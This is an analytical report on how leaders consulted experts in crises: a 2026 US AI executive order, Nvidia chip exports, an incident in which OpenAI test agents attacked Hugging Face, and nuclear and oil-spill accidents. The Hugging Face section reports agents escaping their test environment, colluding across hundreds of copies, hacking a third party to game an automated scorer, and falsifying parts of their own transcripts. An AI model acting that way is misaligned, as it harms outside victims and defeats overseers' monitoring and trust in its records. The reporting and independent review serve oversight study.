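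The May draft was much milder than that. It would have set up a voluntary scheme for any model whose cyber abilities crossed a secret threshold, according to the text in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. A developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Anthropic and OpenAI both favoured the scheme, but industry officials had asked the White House to cut the 90 days to 14, according to Politico's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026).

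### The calls before the signing

Trump planned to sign the order on the afternoon of Thursday 21 May, with technology executives beside him. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

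The account of Sacks's actions rests on unnamed officials, though several news organisations reported much the same story. He had left his White House post in late March. According to *Silicon override* (2026), a Washington Post report, three officials briefed him on the order earlier that week, including Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Sacks told them that he could accept it, though he wanted a shorter review period. On Wednesday night he began raising objections. A White House official told Cai and colleagues that Sacks phoned the president on Thursday morning "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it".

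The Post's sources also described Sacks's arguments and how the officials who drafted the order answered them. Sacks said reviews would slow American companies down and help China, and could hold up even small updates to a model. The officials replied that the order would not delay minor updates. He also feared that a future administration would abuse the system, perhaps by making it compulsory. They replied that the order would not bind a future administration anyway. That did not address his concern, because a future president could still take over the testing system the order had set up.

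Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg may have had no part in the decision. The Post reported that both had warned Trump against the order, and Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that they spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk called the Post's story false. He wrote that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reported that Meta also said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards.

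Musk's denial is consistent with the account of one of the Post's sources, who said that the two calls took place on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had spoken to reporters, and that Trump then told his staff the order could not move forward. The calls could still have turned a short postponement into a longer one, but there is no public record of what anyone said.

### What changed by 2 June

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that their models kept getting more powerful and that it could not put off the order forever. Senior officials met at the White House on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone, and Trump approved the order that night. He signed it the next day without a ceremony.

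The leaked draft and the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) are nearly identical.

| Provision | May draft | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Longest period of early government access | 90 days | 30 days |
| Who decides which models the order covers | Director of the National Security Agency | The same |
| Whether companies must take part | No | No |
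| Clause ruling out compulsory licences | Included | Included, in the same words |
| Commerce Department's part | Agencies consult the head of its standards institute | Agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through the head of the institute |

In both texts, the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with its trusted partners, which may happen well before public release. Several news reports instead described them as 30 days before public release.

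The comparison also helps to test what people said about Sacks. An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited him with securing the 30-day period and keeping the scheme voluntary, and said that he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had pushed for the clause against compulsory licences. The claim about the 30 days is consistent with the texts. But the scheme was already voluntary in May and already included the licensing clause, so Sacks did not secure either by stopping the ceremony, although he may have done so earlier in the drafting.

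Sacks himself claimed another concession in a post quoted by NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). He wrote that participants had agreed to apply the order only to models with a major jump in cyber abilities, such as Mythos, and not to new versions of existing models. The signed text has no such limit and leaves the threshold to the National Security Agency, so the agreement, if it exists, depends on the people who made it remembering and honouring it.

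### Why Trump changed his mind

Critics saw the episode as capture by people with an interest in weak rules. Sacks is a technology investor, and government waivers had let him keep some of his AI holdings while in office. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the industry also had allies in the National Economic Council and the vice president's office. But two of the companies with the most at stake supported the order, and if this was capture, it achieved fairly little. The industry officials who asked for 14 days got 30. A former counsel to Vice President JD Vance concluded in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over delay but "lost the war".

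A kinder view is that Sacks raised a good objection late. Ninety days is a long time in AI, as the order's supporters admitted. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) thought the scheme worthwhile despite its drawbacks, but accepted that a company taking part would release its models later than one that did not. They also doubted that CAISI had the resources to review every model, and cited a recent three-month period in which six came out. At that rate, if the government held each model for the full period, a 90-day limit would leave this small centre with about six models under review at any time, compared with about two under a 30-day limit.

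The shorter period may well have been an improvement. Sacks called it a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. But he had already asked for a shorter period at his briefing, and the officials could have negotiated it that week without cancelling anything. The published accounts describe people bargaining over 14, 30 and 90 days but don't mention anyone asking the testers how long a proper test takes.

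Trump may instead have followed his own instincts. One source told Axios that he delayed mainly because he "just hates regulation". He had scrapped Joe Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office, and in December 2025 he signed an order aimed at curbing state AI laws. Four people also told Cai and colleagues that he delayed partly because several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. However, his dislike of regulation cannot explain why he signed almost the same text 12 days later.

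The most likely explanation combines these. Trump was never keen on the order, Sacks gave him a reason to stop it at the last moment, and his senior staff later persuaded him to change his mind. Sacks's call changed the date and probably the length of the review period, but little else. The evidence does not show whether he was protecting his investments or acting on views he had long expressed publicly, and his advice could have been the same either way.

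The two decisions also differed in how Trump heard the arguments. On the morning of 21 May he heard Sacks's objections in a private call that the order's drafters did not know about. On 1 June Sacks and the order's supporters took part in the same meeting, and Trump decided that night. The later decision also followed 11 more days of work, so the format may not be the only reason it went better. Still, officials who hear an objection can answer it or change the text.

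Stopping the order also did not keep the government out of the companies' decisions. The White House had reportedly already blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, with no published rules for such decisions. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that without an agreed process, the government would have to improvise under pressure when responding to a serious AI cyberattack. A 12-day delay did little visible harm in May 2026, but it would matter much more if a dangerous model were already loose.

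### Jensen Huang and the H20 chip

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use for frontier AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had no government post in 2025, but he could get a meeting with the president, and his company had billions of dollars at stake in one decision.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, to stay within the export limits that the Biden administration tightened in 2023. On 9 April 2025, NPR, citing two unnamed sources, reported that the White House had dropped a plan to restrict sales of the chip there after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-seat dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Any effect the dinner had did not last, because the Trump administration told Nvidia the same day that it would need a licence to sell the chip in China, which in practice stopped the sales. Nvidia disclosed the requirement in a filing six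 days later and warned that it could cost the company up to $5.5 billion.

Huang continued to argue in public that export controls had failed, because they pushed Chinese customers towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and helped those suppliers improve. He met Trump at the White House in July, and on 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.

Huang was not the only person asking for this. Sacks made a similar argument about Huawei, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China. But by Trump's own account, Huang played a large part. Trump told reporters in August that he had asked Huang for 20 per cent of the revenue from the Chinese sales and that Huang had bargained him down to 15. In July he had told an audience that he once thought of breaking up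 Nvidia, before he learned more about the company. The evidence of Huang's influence is therefore better than the evidence of Musk's or Zuckerberg's in 2026, although nobody can separate his influence from the effect of the trade talks.

The objections came mostly from national-security specialists. Twenty of them, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick in late July asking him to reverse the decision. They warned that the chips could help China's armed forces and that Nvidia might have fewer to sell to American customers. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, also objected.

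Much of the dispute was about how good the H20 was, which depended on its use. Trump called it obsolete, which was reasonable for training new models, where it was far weaker than Nvidia's best chips. The letter's signatories were more concerned about running finished models, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. The H20 could beat the H100 at that work, and the United States had already barred the H100 from China. An engineer with no stake in the sale could have explained this to the president in a few minutes.

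Huang knew the chip better than anyone in government, but he had no special knowledge of what China's armed forces would do with it. His claim that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology was a forecast. Chinese regulators soon discouraged companies from buying the H20 and Nvidia sold very few, so neither his forecast nor the critics' fears about the chip came true. In December 2025 Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much stronger chip, the H200.

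Everyone knew that Huang wanted to sell chips, so Trump could at least allow for his conflict of interest. The bigger weakness was that Huang made his case to Trump in person before the decision, while the 20 specialists wrote to another official two weeks after it.

### Who knew what about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when they escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and of an internal prototype that led the attack.

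OpenAI learned about a week later that its agents had done this. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) give the sequence of events, but differ by a day on when OpenAI first got in touch.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Detected the attack and stopped it | Did not know about it |
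| 16 | Announced an attack by an unidentified AI agent, which it had reported to law enforcement | Could now read about the attack |
| 16 or 17 | Heard from OpenAI | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 | No new information | Received an internal alert and began investigating |
| 20 | Told OpenAI that it had already cancelled the stolen login details | Realised that its own agents were responsible |
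| 21 | Said it believed OpenAI had no malicious intent | Publicly accepted responsibility |

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw models reaching the open internet, and an alert in June did not stop the testing, according to the company's own report as described in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

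OpenAI therefore had the logs that explained the attack, but nobody there had connected them to the news. If a minister had phoned the company on 17 July to ask who was behind the attack, its staff would probably have answered honestly that they themselves were worried customers. Law enforcement knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that it was the source.

OpenAI then took five weeks to publish a full account. Fortune reported that two days after the company accepted responsibility, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because it was still investigating. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noted that OpenAI had offered only seven bullet points when Hugging Face published a detailed technical account in late July. OpenAI's 37-page report followed on 26 August, but it still left out the instructions that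 researchers had given the agents. Outsiders would need those instructions to judge how far the agents had departed from them.

Hugging Face's account also changed over time. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company's first notice mentioned limited internal data and login details, its later report added findings about customers' content, and a correction on 30 July changed what it had said about other companies' part in the incident. The first notice had said that the company was still assessing the effects on customers. Governments should expect such revisions even from a careful victim with a strong incentive to find out what happened.

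### What METR and Redwood Research could check

OpenAI asked two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment from the company. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the findings and the terms of the investigation.

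The terms limited what the investigators could review. OpenAI chose the period, mainly 7 to 13 July. The investigators did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later damage to OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, although they stated that, apart from cases they had marked, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not confirm its claims, including the claim that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the attack.

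Within those limits, Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The review also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Many news reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test, but the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other.

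The difference would matter to an official trying to predict what such agents would do next. An official who thought the agents were trying to get the answers would expect them to stop once they had them, but these agents had the answers more than a day before the attack began.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. All the falsification they saw was minor and aimed at the automated scorer, not at people. But those transcripts are the main evidence of what the agents did, so a company can in good faith hand over records that its own system has altered.

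### How far to rely on company experts during an incident

An emergency response needed several things that only OpenAI's staff could do: shut down the remaining agents, identify the unreleased model, find the transcripts, explain how the test was supposed to work, and check whether the same agents had attacked anyone else. Without their help, Hugging Face could stop the attack on its own systems but could not discover who was behind it.

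OpenAI's experts were less reliable on whether OpenAI was involved at all, because the answer depended on monitoring that had failed. Possible lawsuits and damage to their reputation also gave them reason to be cautious about what they published. There is no good evidence that they lied. The delay before 20 July seems to have been due to ignorance, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility the day after it found out.

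An outside check can correct some of these problems, but not quickly. METR has said that a full independent investigation could take weeks or months, because it would cover what in a model's training caused its behaviour and whether the proposed fixes would work. It said a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner (reported by The Decoder). The review of the Hugging Face attack was a narrower one, and its findings still appeared six weeks after the attack ended.

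In the first days, then, a government will depend on the company's staff for most of the facts. It can reasonably trust them when they report something that damages the company or that the victim's records confirm. If they report no sign of involvement, that is much weaker evidence until officials know which systems the staff have searched.

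## How were experts consulted in nuclear accidents and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill?

In the accidents at Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the Deepwater Horizon oil well, leaders first asked the regulator and the company that ran the site, but neither could tell them enough, so they turned to other experts. At Three Mile Island, outside specialists helped end a false alarm within a day. During the oil spill, a government scientist's overnight calculation helped keep the leaking well shut. Japan's prime minister appointed his own advisers after the Fukushima accident, but they started too late to help in the worst days.

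### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and part of its fuel melted. Two days later President Jimmy Carter sent Harold Denton, a senior official of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to the site as his representative. Denton reported to the White House, advised Governor Dick Thornburgh and spoke to the press. According to PBS, he travelled with Victor Stello, who ran the NRC division that oversaw reactors in operation.

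Thornburgh had already advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave. Over the weekend, any wider evacuation depended mainly on whether a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor would explode. The hydrogen had formed when the hot metal around the fuel reacted with steam. It could explode only if mixed with enough oxygen, and radiation was producing some by splitting water molecules.

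On Saturday evening Denton told reporters that there was no near-term danger and no disagreement between him and his colleagues at NRC headquarters. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a history by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, they did disagree, and Denton told Stello to take the problem to outside experts.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, an inquiry chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, described what happened on Sunday 1 April. Roger Mattson, another senior NRC official, met three of the five NRC commissioners, and they agreed on these estimates:

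- The bubble was already 5 per cent oxygen and was gaining about one percentage point a day.
- It could burn at 5 per cent oxygen and detonate at 11 per cent.
- It would not ignite by itself below 900°F (about 480°C).

On these figures the bubble was about six days from being able to detonate, though it could already burn.

Stello thought the oxygen estimate was wrong. Headquarters had counted the oxygen that radiation was producing but had left out the reaction that removed it. Reactors of this type normally run with some hydrogen in their cooling water. The hydrogen combines with the oxygen to form water, so oxygen does not build up. The damaged reactor had plenty of hydrogen, so the same reaction should have protected it.

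Mattson and Stello had not spoken since Friday morning when they compared their answers in an airport hangar, minutes before President Carter landed. Mattson recalled Stello saying, "I can't prove it yet, but I don't believe it." Denton had about five minutes to decide what to tell Carter. He said that the danger from the bubble was still uncertain, and Carter toured the plant anyway.

More experts sided with Mattson, including people from the national laboratories and the Navy's reactor programme, but Stello had the better argument, and people who built such reactors could check it quickly. That afternoon NRC staff telephoned outside experts, including some at the manufacturers Westinghouse and General Electric, and by three o'clock Mattson was convinced that the bubble would not explode. The NRC also discussed the chemistry by telephone with Harold Schwarz, a radiation specialist. Schwarz's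 *Radiation Chemistry of the Three Mile River Accident* describes about 1,000 cubic feet of hydrogen at high pressure above ten times that volume of water.

The correction took longer to reach headquarters. Shortly before four o'clock, three commissioners there concluded that Thornburgh should advise everyone within two miles to leave, unless the experts at the plant had better information. One of them telephoned the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, at the plant, and Hendrie assured him that there was no problem. The commissioners probably prevented a needless evacuation by making their advice conditional and checking the condition before calling Thornburgh.

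By late that Sunday afternoon the NRC knew that the bubble would not explode, but it told neither the public nor Thornburgh that it had miscalculated. It also kept quiet about signs that the bubble was shrinking, partly because its experts were not yet absolutely certain of them. On Monday Denton told reporters that the oxygen estimate had been "too conservative", but he never said outright that it was wrong. In a June memorandum to Mattson, staff of the NRC (1979) still could not say how much of the bubble had been hydrogen, and thought that some or even most of it might have been steam.

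Local officials had even less information than the governor. After Denton arrived, the state government focused on the federal effort and almost stopped sending useful information to the counties. Late Saturday night, a state senator warned that Dauphin County would order its own evacuation at nine the next morning unless the state told it more.

With Denton there, the president had one person to ask, and Denton was honest with him about a disagreement he had denied in public. Denton also had a colleague who was willing to contradict headquarters. But the two experts should have spoken on Saturday, because they worked separately for two days on a problem that a few telephone calls settled in an afternoon.

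### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. At about five that afternoon Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Nobuaki Terasaka, the head of the nuclear regulator, where the plant's emergency generators were, and Terasaka could not say. This account comes from *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, by the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations. The government set up the committee, and the prime minister nominated its ten members.

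Kan then asked the plant's owner, TEPCO, to send people who could explain the situation. Four came, led by a senior executive, Ichiro Takekuro. They explained that the fuel would soon be damaged if the water level fell, and that the batteries for the back-up cooling would last about eight hours. But TEPCO had given them few details about the plant. They had expected a short visit, and once they realised they had to stay, they gathered what facts they could by mobile phone.

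The main scientist in Kan's office was Haruki Madarame, who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission, a standing advisory body. Madarame and his colleagues gave their advice on the spot and the commission approved it afterwards, so in the first hours Kan was mostly hearing Madarame's own opinion.

Kan believed that he knew more about nuclear technology than his ministers did, so he flew to the plant the next morning and took Madarame with him. Both men later recalled that Kan asked on the way whether hydrogen could explode. Madarame said that it would not, because the containment vessel around the reactor was filled with nitrogen and held no oxygen. His answer was reasonable for the vessel, but hydrogen was leaking out of it into the reactor building, which was full of air. The Unit 1 building exploded at 15:36 that day, and Kan's group learned of the explosion from television.

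That evening they discussed whether to pump seawater into the Unit 1 reactor. Kan asked whether this could restart a nuclear chain reaction, and Madarame, by his own later account, replied that the chance was not zero. A politician can easily hear this as a warning, although a scientist may say it about almost any unlikely event. Salt absorbs some of the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going, so seawater was less likely than fresh water to restart one. The Investigation Committee reported that the other officials stayed silent or gave vague explanations, and that this left the ministers with "strong distrust".

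TEPCO had already started pumping when Takekuro telephoned Masao Yoshida, the head of the plant, and told him to stop because Kan had not decided. Yoshida pretended to agree and kept pumping. Advice from Kan's office usually changed little because Yoshida had already reached the same conclusion. When Yoshida and Kan's office disagreed, TEPCO mostly deferred to the office, even though the people there knew less about the state of the reactors. One of the committee's examples is the decision to put fresh water into the Unit 3 reactor.

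Poor communication nearly caused a worse mistake on the night of 14 March. Yoshida was considering sending away everyone except the staff needed to control the reactors. TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, telephoned ministers about this but did not make clear that anyone would stay. Ministers and advisers spent hours discussing what they took to be a plan to abandon the plant. At about four in the morning, Kan summoned Shimizu and asked him about it, and Shimizu said TEPCO had no such plan. Kan then set up a joint headquarters inside TEPCO's building so that the government could get information directly from the company.

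Over the following two weeks Kan appointed several special advisers to the Cabinet. One was Toshiso Kosako, a University of Tokyo professor who specialised in radiation safety. Others included two professors of reactor engineering from the Tokyo Institute of Technology, the vice-president of another technical university and the director of a centre on national security and crisis management. The Investigation Committee found that Kan wanted them because officials had not informed him in time or explained the accident convincingly.

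These appointments were a reasonable response to the regulator's poor advice, but they came late. The committee dates five of them to between 20 and 29 March, after the explosions and the arguments over cooling water. The government was also slow to strengthen the standing body, the Nuclear Safety Commission. It didn't add Kenkichi Hirose, a former head of the regulator, to the commission's senior staff until 28 March, even though he had been advising the industry ministry since about 13 March.

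Personal advisers could also disagree with Kan in public. Kosako resigned at the end of April in protest at the government's radiation limit for schools, which he thought was too high for children. His resignation gave parents a warning they might not have heard from a civil servant, but it also left them to decide whether to believe an expert or the government.

The inquiries criticised the way Kan's office worked more than his choice of advisers. A separate inquiry by Japan's parliament concluded that the office had disrupted the chain of command by intervening directly. Its criticism mainly concerned the first days, before most of the special advisers arrived. A decade later, the 10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022) still criticised a conservatism in Japan that kept politicians and scientists from working as partners, and found the same weakness in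 the response to COVID-19.

Better information in the first two days would have helped Kan more than additional professors in the second week. The joint headquarters gave him better information, as did Masaya Yasui, an industry ministry official. The ministry moved Yasui to the regulator on 13 March because Kan's staff had asked for someone who could explain the situation precisely.

### Steven Chu's science team

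On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and oil began pouring from the well almost a mile below the surface. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had no more than five people in Houston to oversee BP's attempts to stop the leak. When senior officials asked two of the regulator's staff what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company. The exchange appears in *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the presidential inquiry, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill.

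On 10 May President Barack Obama told his energy secretary, Steven Chu, to form a team of scientists. Chu, a physicist with a Nobel Prize, telephoned several people the next day and asked them to meet BP in Houston at 6:30 the following morning. They included:

- Tom Hunter, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, who became Chu's deputy for the spill
- George Cooper, a petroleum engineer from the University of California
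- Alexander Slocum, an engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had done some work on drilling
- Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped to design the first hydrogen bomb and to put out oil-well fires in Kuwait

Chu brought the team together in two days, but it took several weeks to become useful. Most members had to learn how deepwater wells work. Neither the team nor the national laboratory engineers who supported it had a formal place in the command structure. The laboratory engineers worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's building and the regulators on the third, and one regulator who was there for more than two months never dealt with the engineers. BP answered questions but volunteered little, so officials had to know what to ask for.

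This changed on the night of 28 May, after BP had failed to stop the oil by pumping heavy mud into the well. BP was discussing the failure in private when a regulator and a Coast Guard admiral walked in and said they had a right to be there. From then on the scientists reviewed BP's plans and made it prepare for the worst cases. In June the Coast Guard ordered BP to submit every decision about containing the oil for review before acting on it.

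BP's head of engineering, Paul Tooms, complained that the scientists slowed the work down and that BP already knew how to manage risk. The government had less confidence in BP's risk management because BP's well had just blown out. But some of the scientists' ideas wasted time. At their request, BP fitted a pressure gauge to a loose cap on the well, although some of the laboratory engineers doubted that it would produce useful data. Teams at three laboratories then tried to interpret readings from a gauge that was probably frozen. However, BP later used Garwin's suggestion for collecting oil through pipes on the failed safety valve.

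The government also consulted BP's competitors, often in conference calls with 30 or more people. One participant described calls with no agenda in which people talked over one another, and was embarrassed to learn that he had been speaking to Chu. The companies worried about being sued for their advice and rarely saw the confidential data. Their advice was still valuable. On 13 July, two hours before an important test of the well, Exxon and Shell raised risks that neither BP nor the government had considered. Officials delayed the test for a day while other experts looked into the risks.

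### The estimates of the flow

Early in the spill, nobody had a reliable estimate of how much oil was escaping. The commission found that the first official figure came from BP without supporting evidence, according to PBS's *Report Federal Government Underestimated Underreported Oil Spill Size*. The next came from an unsolicited one-page note from a government scientist. He had little experience estimating oil flows and called his figure "very rough", but it remained the official estimate for a month.

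| Date in 2010 | Barrels a day | How experts reached the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | up to 1,000 | BP gave no evidence |
| 28 April | 5,000 | One scientist's rough note |
| Late May | at least 11,000 | Oil collected by a tube in the broken pipe, with an allowance for the other leak |
| Late May | 12,000 to 19,000 | Oil on the surface, measured from the air and adjusted for what had evaporated or been removed |
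| Late May | at least 12,000 to 25,000 | Speed of the escaping oil in underwater video |
| August | 53,000 just before the well closed | Pressure in the closed well and a model of the reservoir |

The May figures came from the Flow Rate Technical Group, whose teams each used a different method. The Department of the Interior's *Flow Rate Group Provides Preliminary Best Estimate Of Oil Flowing* said that the estimate from the tube did not depend on the other teams' calculations. The Flow Rate Technical Group's *FRTG Summary Preliminary Report* said that each method had limitations and biases. All three May figures were still far too low. Two were minimums, and the aerial measurement could not count oil that never reached the surface.

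Later work supported the August estimate. According to the Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies*, the estimate was uncertain by about 10 per cent and implied a total spill of 4.9 million barrels. A team led by NOAA, the US government's ocean and weather agency, reached nearly the same average flow from chemical measurements alone. The paper *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* put the rate at roughly 50,000 to 70,000 barrels a day.

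The underestimates mattered because BP used them in its planning. Tooms said pumping mud into the well was unlikely to work if more than 15,000 barrels a day were flowing out. Government engineers had modelled the operation at 5,000 barrels a day. On the day it began, a BP engineer told a senior official that the limit was about 13,000. The official replied that a new estimate was about to come out, with a lower bound of 12,000 to 25,000. BP went ahead anyway. Its chief executive publicly gave the operation a 60 to 70 per cent chance of success, though privately one contractor who worked on it thought the chance was "tiny".

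BP then misread the failure, thinking that the mud had probably escaped through burst safety disks in the well's steel lining. If so, closing the well from the top might force oil out sideways through the rock and up through the seabed, where nobody could contain it. BP and the government therefore set aside capping the well. Several government scientists later concluded that the mud had more likely failed because the oil was flowing too fast. A better estimate of the flow in early May might have allowed BP to cap the well sooner, though it would still have needed time to build the cap.

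BP was a poor source for this number, because US law fines companies for each barrel they spill. In 2012, BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over its statements about the flow. However, the 5,000 figure came from a government scientist with no financial interest in a low estimate, and the government could have commissioned proper measurements much earlier.

### The decision to keep the well shut

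By July BP had built a tight-fitting cap that could close the well completely. The government wanted to be sure that the lining would hold, so it planned a test. The team would close the cap and watch the pressure, which would rise less than expected if oil was leaking into the rock. Government and BP scientists agreed beforehand what they would do at each pressure, measured in pounds per square inch (psi):

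| Pressure after closing | Likely meaning | Agreed action |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6,000 psi | A serious leak | Reopen within six hours |
| 6,000 to 7,500 psi | A slow leak, or a reservoir emptier than expected | Keep shut for up to 24 hours |
| Above 7,500 psi | No significant leak | Keep shut for 48 hours |

The scientists had calculated that about 100,000 barrels would have to leak before oil reached the seabed. For safety, the government allowed for only 20,000.

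BP closed the cap on the afternoon of 15 July. According to *Capping Stack*, a page from the drilling trade association IADC, the pressure rose to about 6,600 psi, in the middle range that one senior official called "purgatory". One of the scientists said his model implied a leak of about 3,500 barrels a day. Garwin, who had opposed the test, argued for reopening the well immediately. After an hour and a half the science advisers agreed with him, and apparently nobody in the meeting argued for keeping it closed.

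Rear Admiral Kevin Cook of the Coast Guard then reminded the decision-makers that they had planned for this result and agreed to wait 24 hours. He was not the best scientist involved, but he remembered what the scientists had decided under less pressure. Waiting overnight was a fairly small risk, because a leak of 3,500 barrels a day would have taken nearly six days to reach even the cautious limit of 20,000 barrels.

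### Paul Hsieh's model

The government now needed to know whether a well with no leak could produce such a low pressure. It gave the job to Paul Hsieh, a government hydrologist in California who had studied groundwater and never worked on oil before that summer. A colleague in Houston photographed the pressure curve and sent it to his phone, because BP was restricting the data for fear of insider trading. *The Deepwater Horizon Disaster and Modeling Under Pressure* (2020), in the magazine Eos, describes how he worked alone through the night.

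Hickman, Hsieh and colleagues (2012), in *Scientific basis for safely shutting in the Macondo Well*, set out the method. It had five main steps:

1. Hsieh represented the reservoir as a square block of porous rock with the well in the middle and sealed sides. He used a government program for groundwater, since oil and water move through rock according to the same basic equations.
2. He used BP's figures for the rock and the oil, including how easily oil could flow through the rock and how much the rock could be compressed.
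3. He had the model release 55,000 barrels a day for 86 days. That comes to about 4.7 million barrels, or some 4 per cent of the 110 million that BP thought the reservoir had held.
4. He then closed the simulated well in six equal steps, to imitate the way BP had shut the cap.
5. He assumed that the well had no leak and compared the simulated pressure over the next six hours with the curve in the photograph.

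The most important assumption was BP's estimate that the rock around the oil held four times as much water as there was oil. As the reservoir emptied, that water would expand and push on the oil, which would keep the pressure up. The scientists had partly based their 7,500 psi threshold on this estimate. When Hsieh ran the model with no surrounding water, the simulated pressure was close to 6,600 psi.

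The match did not prove that the well was sound, because a leak could have produced a similar reading. Hickman and colleagues wrote that the match showed only that there was a "reasonable scenario" without a leak. But most of the advisers had taken the low pressure as evidence of a leak the night before, and Hsieh had shown that it could have an ordinary cause.

He checked his arithmetic by running the model three times, once in oil-industry units, once in metric units and once with different computer code. He had no time to explain the problem to a colleague, and nobody else on the government's science team had experience of this kind of modelling. Nobody else examined the result until the next morning, when he presented it by conference call and BP gave its own case for keeping the well shut. People who were there disagree about which presentation counted for more. The Jackson School of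 Geosciences' *Uncharted Waters* reported that some of the team still thought a leak was the best explanation, and that Chu weighed the different views and decided to keep the well closed.

Hsieh relied on BP's figures for the reservoir, so his analysis was not fully independent. If those figures had been badly wrong, both presentations could have been wrong in the same way. The government therefore treated his model as a prediction to test. It reviewed the decision every six hours at first, while ships and underwater vehicles searched for signs of escaping oil. The government would have reopened the well if they had found a leak.

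After about two days, the pressure readings showed that the model's square reservoir was wrong. Hsieh replaced it with a long, narrow channel, which also fitted the local geology better, and lowered the model's flow rate to 50,000 barrels a day. The well never leaked, and the revised model matched the readings until early August, when BP pumped mud and cement into the well. BP's scientists were also modelling the pressure, and Hsieh said working with them was tense at first but became friendlier, according to Service to America Medals' *Paul A. Hsieh*.

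One specialist changed a decision that Nobel-level physicists were about to get wrong. The government could safely rely on him because he stated his assumptions, others had the data to test them, and the decision could be reversed within hours. Lindemann's forecast about German morale had none of these safeguards.

### Limits of the comparison with AI

All three accidents involved well-understood physics and chemistry. Stello could point to a reaction that happens in every reactor of that type, and Hsieh could use equations scientists had relied on for decades. Nobody has similar equations to predict what an AI agent will do next from a few hours of records. Experts on an AI emergency may therefore disagree for longer, and calling a rival company may not resolve the disagreement, because its engineers will not have studied the same model.

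The instruments were also simpler. Some gauges on the Macondo well were broken or inaccurate, but their errors were not deliberate, whereas in July 2026 OpenAI's agents altered some of their records to get a better score.

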